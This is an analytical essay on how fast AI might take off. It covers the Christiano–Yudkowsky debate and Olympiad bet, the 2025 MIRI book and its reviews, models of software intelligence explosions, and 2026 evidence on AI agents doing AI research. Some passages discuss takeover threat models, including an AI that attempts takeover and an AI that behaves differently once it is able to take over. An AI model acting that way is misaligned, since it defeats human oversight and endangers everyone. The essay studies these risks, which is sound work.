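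In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a new result that tested their views. A system called EfficientZero had learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play, and its average score relative to human players was 2.7 times the previous best. Yudkowsky first said that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view "straight-up", because it came from the line of research he considered closest to general AI. He preferred to ask how much more data an older system would need to match it. By one estimate, the more data-efficient version of DeepMind's MuZero would need about four times as much as EfficientZero.

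Christiano answered that a fourfold gain wasn't very surprising in a neglected area. The previous record on this test belonged not to MuZero but to a small academic group, whose system was better at predicting what would happen in the game. EfficientZero roughly combined such predictions with MuZero's method of searching ahead. Christiano put the chance of a jump like this at perhaps 10 percent or somewhat more. He would have been really surprised if the same paper had supplied a crucial ingredient for robotics, where much larger and better-funded teams were already at work.

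In this exchange, Christiano agreed that his view depends on powerful AI coming from a crowded field, one that gets more work than language models did in 2021. Yudkowsky thought the last step could just as easily come from an area that few people had worked on for two years. So far the most general systems have come from language models, which became a very crowded field. This supports Christiano's view, though it doesn't rule out a neglected idea later, such as the one Byrnes expects.

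### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for predictions on which they differed, and Christiano (2022) set out the one they settled on in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They estimated the chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, could win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano said under 8 percent and Yudkowsky said over 16 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under his rule was usually the sixth.

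Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16 percent chance, twice Christiano's 8 percent, so a win would count as one bit of evidence in his favor. If no AI won, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84 percent.

Yudkowsky won the bet. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that in July 2025 Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six Olympiad problems within the 4.5-hour limit and scored 35 out of 42. The Olympiad's coordinators graded its answers. OpenAI's model got the same score, and Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that both systems failed only on problem 6. A prediction market on the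 bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, resolved to yes that December, and a commenter on Christiano's post reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

The gold medal is weaker evidence that AI improved in a jump than that it improved sooner than Christiano and Yudkowsky expected. Both had thought gold unlikely, and Christiano had said in advance that it might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 percent to 50 percent. But he also said that the bet tested little about whether progress is continuous, because few people had worked on proving theorems with AI and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. DeepMind's earlier systems had already scored 28 points in 2024, a silver medal, although they needed two to three days of computing and experts to translate the problems.

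Other possible bets had worse problems. Yudkowsky suggested betting on whether the world economy would double in any four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly collect his winnings until just before the world ended.

### Does the 2025 book need a fast takeoff?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. The book discusses recursive self-improvement, but its online supplement treats it as only one way progress could suddenly speed up. MIRI also suggests that today's models may lack one component, perhaps long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and could leap ahead once someone adds it.

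Based on the difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains, the supplement says that a model three or four times larger than today's might cross a similar threshold. It also says that AI might instead need a new design and a decade of research. By MIRI's own figures, models grew about a thousandfold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, equivalent to about five fourfold increases, and no takeoff followed. The brain-size comparison therefore gives little reason to expect a takeoff from the next increase, although the larger models did become much more useful.

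MIRI calls a very rapid takeoff through self-improvement "decently likely" but says the book's conclusion doesn't depend on it. The argument requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us. A possible threshold is mainly a reason to act early, because people can't count on having much time once AI is slightly better than everyone at everything.

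Clara Collier disagrees in *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*. She says the book spends two sentences of its introduction on fast takeoff and never explains why we should expect it. Yet the book also says humanity gets only one real chance to make superintelligence safe, which Collier thinks makes sense only if a superintelligence differs so much from earlier AIs that studying them teaches us nothing useful. If progress is continuous, researchers can learn from their failures on weaker systems. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but that it has spent plenty of time there.

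MIRI researcher Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's fictional takeover deliberately features AIs that can't improve themselves much and don't become vastly superintelligent until after people have lost control. He adds that fast progress needn't produce a single dominant AI, and that the book allows for thousands. Harms compares the problem to an asteroid that we have one chance to deflect. We would learn a lot from earlier spaceflight, but a miss would still kill everyone. Similarly, researchers may learn something from a weak AI that tries to take over and fails, but they don't gain experience with an AI that could succeed.

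In a reply to Harms, Collier conceded that she had been careless to present the most extreme form of intelligence explosion as essential to the book. She still holds that the book's scenario needs a radical break between the first AI with human-level generality and the systems before it.

Harms is right that one fatal failure is enough, however slowly it arrives. But the book also claims that failure is nearly certain, and speed matters a lot to that claim. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the first AI that could take over will closely resemble one that researchers have already tested. Gradual progress therefore makes it harder to be so confident of disaster, though it doesn't guarantee safety. As Harms warns, the AI might still behave differently once it is able to take over.

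### Why limit research as well as chips?

The disagreement also affects policy. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight of these chips cost about $240,000. Collier notes that leading training runs in 2025 used tens of thousands of chips. She argues that the proposal follows from particular beliefs about AI, including that a superintelligence could improve its own code so much that the number of chips would hardly matter.

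If so, a limit on chips gets weaker as algorithms improve. Christiano guessed in 2021 that a year of software progress was worth about as much as doubling the hardware. At that rate, eight chips could do the work of 20,000 after about 11 years. If efficiency tripled every year, it would take about seven years. If Byrnes is right that a gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI once someone finds the missing method, the limit would fail as soon as the method became known.

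The book's plan would therefore also have to stop people from looking for better algorithms. Harms quotes another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, who lists among the book's proposals international treaties, gathering computing hardware where inspectors can monitor it, and an end to any research that might produce superintelligence. MIRI credits its technical governance team with helping on the accompanying draft treaty.

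A research ban is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but a better training algorithm can fit in a short paper that anyone can copy. The ban would also cost more. Collier reports that mainstream AI safety organisations think such policies would be impossible to implement and would ruin the world economy. Harms replies that monitoring chips wouldn't make anyone poorer, though he accepts that a halt could mean giving up large future gains. The book's online appendix says people could keep using existing tools such as ChatGPT, and supports exceptions for medical AI with proper oversight.

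Cannell expects little algorithmic overhang to remain by the time a takeoff could begin. Someone who agrees with him might settle for a limit on chips. Yudkowsky can't, because the more room there is for better algorithms, the less such a limit achieves by itself.

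## What does the use of AI in AI research show so far?

AI can advance without more chips if software keeps getting more efficient, needing less computing power for the same result. How fast it would advance once AI does the research depends largely on the returns to software research, or r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the research makes software four times as efficient, so it needs a quarter of the computing power for the same result.

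In a standard growth model, software efficiency A improves at the rate dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1 − β), where E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and r is λ/β. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A and the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(1 + λ − β). Each doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1:

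| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. But even if r is 0.7, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient in two and a half years. The length of the first doubling can matter as much as r.

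### Estimating r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, measured by the number of researchers. The ratio of the two rates is r, so if efficiency doubles every six months and the number of researchers doubles every year, r is 2. Forethought's rough figure for language models is also six months, between estimates of eight months for training them and about four months for running them. The four-month estimate includes some savings from cheaper hardware. Elsewhere, training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition and every 25 days in the video game Dota, while close to half of all classes of algorithms hardly improved over several decades.

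A second study, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), adjusts r for limited computing power and for AI getting smarter, and estimates it at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It then simulates what happens once a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast as a person. Forethought guesses that this would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, and that software could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching its limits. In the simulations, AI has about a 60 percent chance of making more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of making more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came partly from better hardware.

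The inputs largely determine these results. Forethought treats all values of r in its range as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, and 58 percent of that scale is above 1, so its estimate that progress will "probably" accelerate comes directly from the range. Forethought has little confidence in the specific numbers. Even with these fairly generous inputs, it doesn't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a new paradigm, and Yudkowsky's fastest scenarios are much faster than that.

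### Do ideas get harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find, and that growth in intelligence should therefore slow down. One of his examples is that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

This shows that β is above zero, but progress can still accelerate as long as β is smaller than λ. An 18-fold increase in effort is just over four doublings. Chip density doubled roughly twenty times over the same period, so r for chips was about 5. Returns were far above the threshold even though ideas got much harder to find. Thorstad's argument is stronger for AI software, where r seems to be close enough to 1 that a moderate increase in difficulty would determine whether progress accelerates.

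Intelligence also need not grow in proportion to efficiency. Forethought assumes that each doubling of effective computing power adds the same amount of capability. If so, capability grows with the logarithm of efficiency, much as Goetz argued in 2008, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency adds only about ten times as much capability as a single doubling.

### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

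AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Forethought's simulation assumes that extra thinking can make up for much of a shortage of experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, and AI multiplies labour by 900 while the number of chips stays fixed, the kind of formula Forethought uses gives a 30-fold speed-up in research (the square root of 900). If labour and computing power are harder to substitute for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 1), the speed-up is just under twofold, and more labour can't raise it above two.

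Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can substitute for computing power in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, it substitutes well. When they account for useful experiments getting bigger as the leading models do, the two become complements, and extra labour alone soon stops helping. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025), according to Forethought, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than a tenfold gain in algorithms.

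Much depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), gives a reason to doubt that they can. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested the main innovations on small models and searched the literature for the rest, but could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the remainder came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with computing power. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, compares this effect to dark energy because the influence of both grows with scale.

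This weakens the case for an algorithmic overhang on ordinary computers, since small models have improved by much less than the headline figure. It also means that an AI limited to small experiments could easily overlook an advance like the transformer. But large gains may still be possible on the biggest machines, which AI companies already own.

### How much research does AI do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how well coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves, do the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35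 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The 46 percent figure isn't AI's share of OpenAI's research, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left tasks with an uncertain outcome out of its figures. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

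The September report shows a large increase in labour. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total labour would be 4.1 times as large, and research would go 2 or 1.6 times as fast under the two formulas above. Spending on agents has kept rising since, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which estimates it from the market price of the agents' work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth a day. These figures measure the inputs to research rather than its output.

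OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than ever before, but they had more computing power too. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power, as one would expect if it were scarce and the researchers had more ideas than they had the computing power to test.

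*My picture of the present in AI* explains why a big gain in coding can speed up AI progress overall by only about 1.2 times. Engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of AI progress. When it was written, the best public models could reliably do tasks of only a little over an hour. Agents have improved a lot since then, but the same reasoning applies.

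### Choosing better experiments

If computing power is the bottleneck, AI can help most by wasting less of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data. The AI or human expert being tested decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carried them out for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and their best attempt became the standard.

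The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 percent interval, 1.15 to 4.37). It could use about 10 hours of computing to match a result that took the expert 23. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Efficiency on this measure has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

This is clear evidence of better research labour. The improvement also eases the computing bottleneck, because choosing experiments twice as well is like having chips that run twice as fast. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that improvements in this skill alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They rightly call this a naive extrapolation. Their test problems fit on one chip and come with a quick, reliable score. When they hid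 the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems this could be chance.

The quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no visible acceleration. Recent models reach a given result much sooner than their predecessors, but their results after the full 40 hours have improved only at the old pace. For a takeoff, the quality of those final results may matter more than the speed of reaching a given result.

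Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final entries for new ideas. Some combined or modified published methods, but none contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. The human experts' entries contained no inventions either. Perhaps doing well in 40 hours on one chip doesn't require a new idea, in which case these results don't show that AI can only tune what people have invented.

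### Is AI labour behind the recent acceleration?

Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss and argued that companies should use this loss as a shared safety measure (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, analysed the 13 models in that record. The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

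Loss falls when a company finds better algorithms, but also when it trains the same kind of model with more computing power. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that loss fell faster because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem and then applied the human research and computing power it had accumulated. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, had hardly improved on its loss. This fits gw's account, and it means that "seven times faster" is partly a comparison with an unusually slow period. AI agents may well have helped, but this curve can't show how much.

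The loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models are rewarded for solving problems, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That stage produced much of the progress while the loss stayed flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its general index of AI ability began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when models trained to reason step by step arrived. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the speedup.

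Progress in Anthropic's models sped up later, in late 2025, and many people credited AI labour. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist objects that each company's progress sped up only once, by a factor of about two. Anthropic may have got its gain from reasoning training later than OpenAI. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question for now.

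### An algorithm with a known limit

AI has found a faster method for matrix multiplication and proved a limit on how much faster any method can get. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^3 steps. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI published an AI-discovered method with an exponent of 9/4 (2.25) in October 2026, and that outside researchers have since proved again that it works. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, and formalised the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

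This supports Yudkowsky's view that people can miss a better algorithm for decades and that an AI can find it. But the November proof leaves less room for improvement than many researchers thought, because they had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. The method already reaches the proven minimum, so its exponent can't be lowered further.

We can infer little about learning algorithms from this result, even though neural networks spend most of their computing on matrix multiplication. For tables with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 9/4 cuts the number of steps about threefold if nothing else changes, but large overheads have made many such methods useless in practice. Also, no one has proved a comparable limit for learning. A better learning algorithm might avoid most of the multiplications by needing fewer examples or a smaller network.

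### The expectations of 2013

In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, rapid self-improvement came before protein folding. But DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system that did no AI research, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without any such self-improvement. So an AI can far exceed people at a hard scientific problem without the general ability that Yudkowsky expected to come first. AlphaFold is little evidence about what happens once an AI does have that ability.

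The gradual spread of AI into AI research is more relevant. So far, progress has stayed within human timescales, a narrow range that Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to fall outside. OpenAI's agents took seven months to double their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, and the best models' efficiency with experiments doubles every three months. AI became a mediocre research assistant, then a useful one, much as Christiano predicted. This counts against a version of the claim in which the first AI able to improve AI soon gets far ahead of everyone else.

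The present pace of improvement is much weaker evidence against a takeoff that begins later. Yudkowsky expected a takeoff only once an AI could do AI theory itself, and people still choose what OpenAI works on. As long as each round of improvement has to wait for people, the present pace is a poor guide to the pace without them. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would allow a much more direct test.
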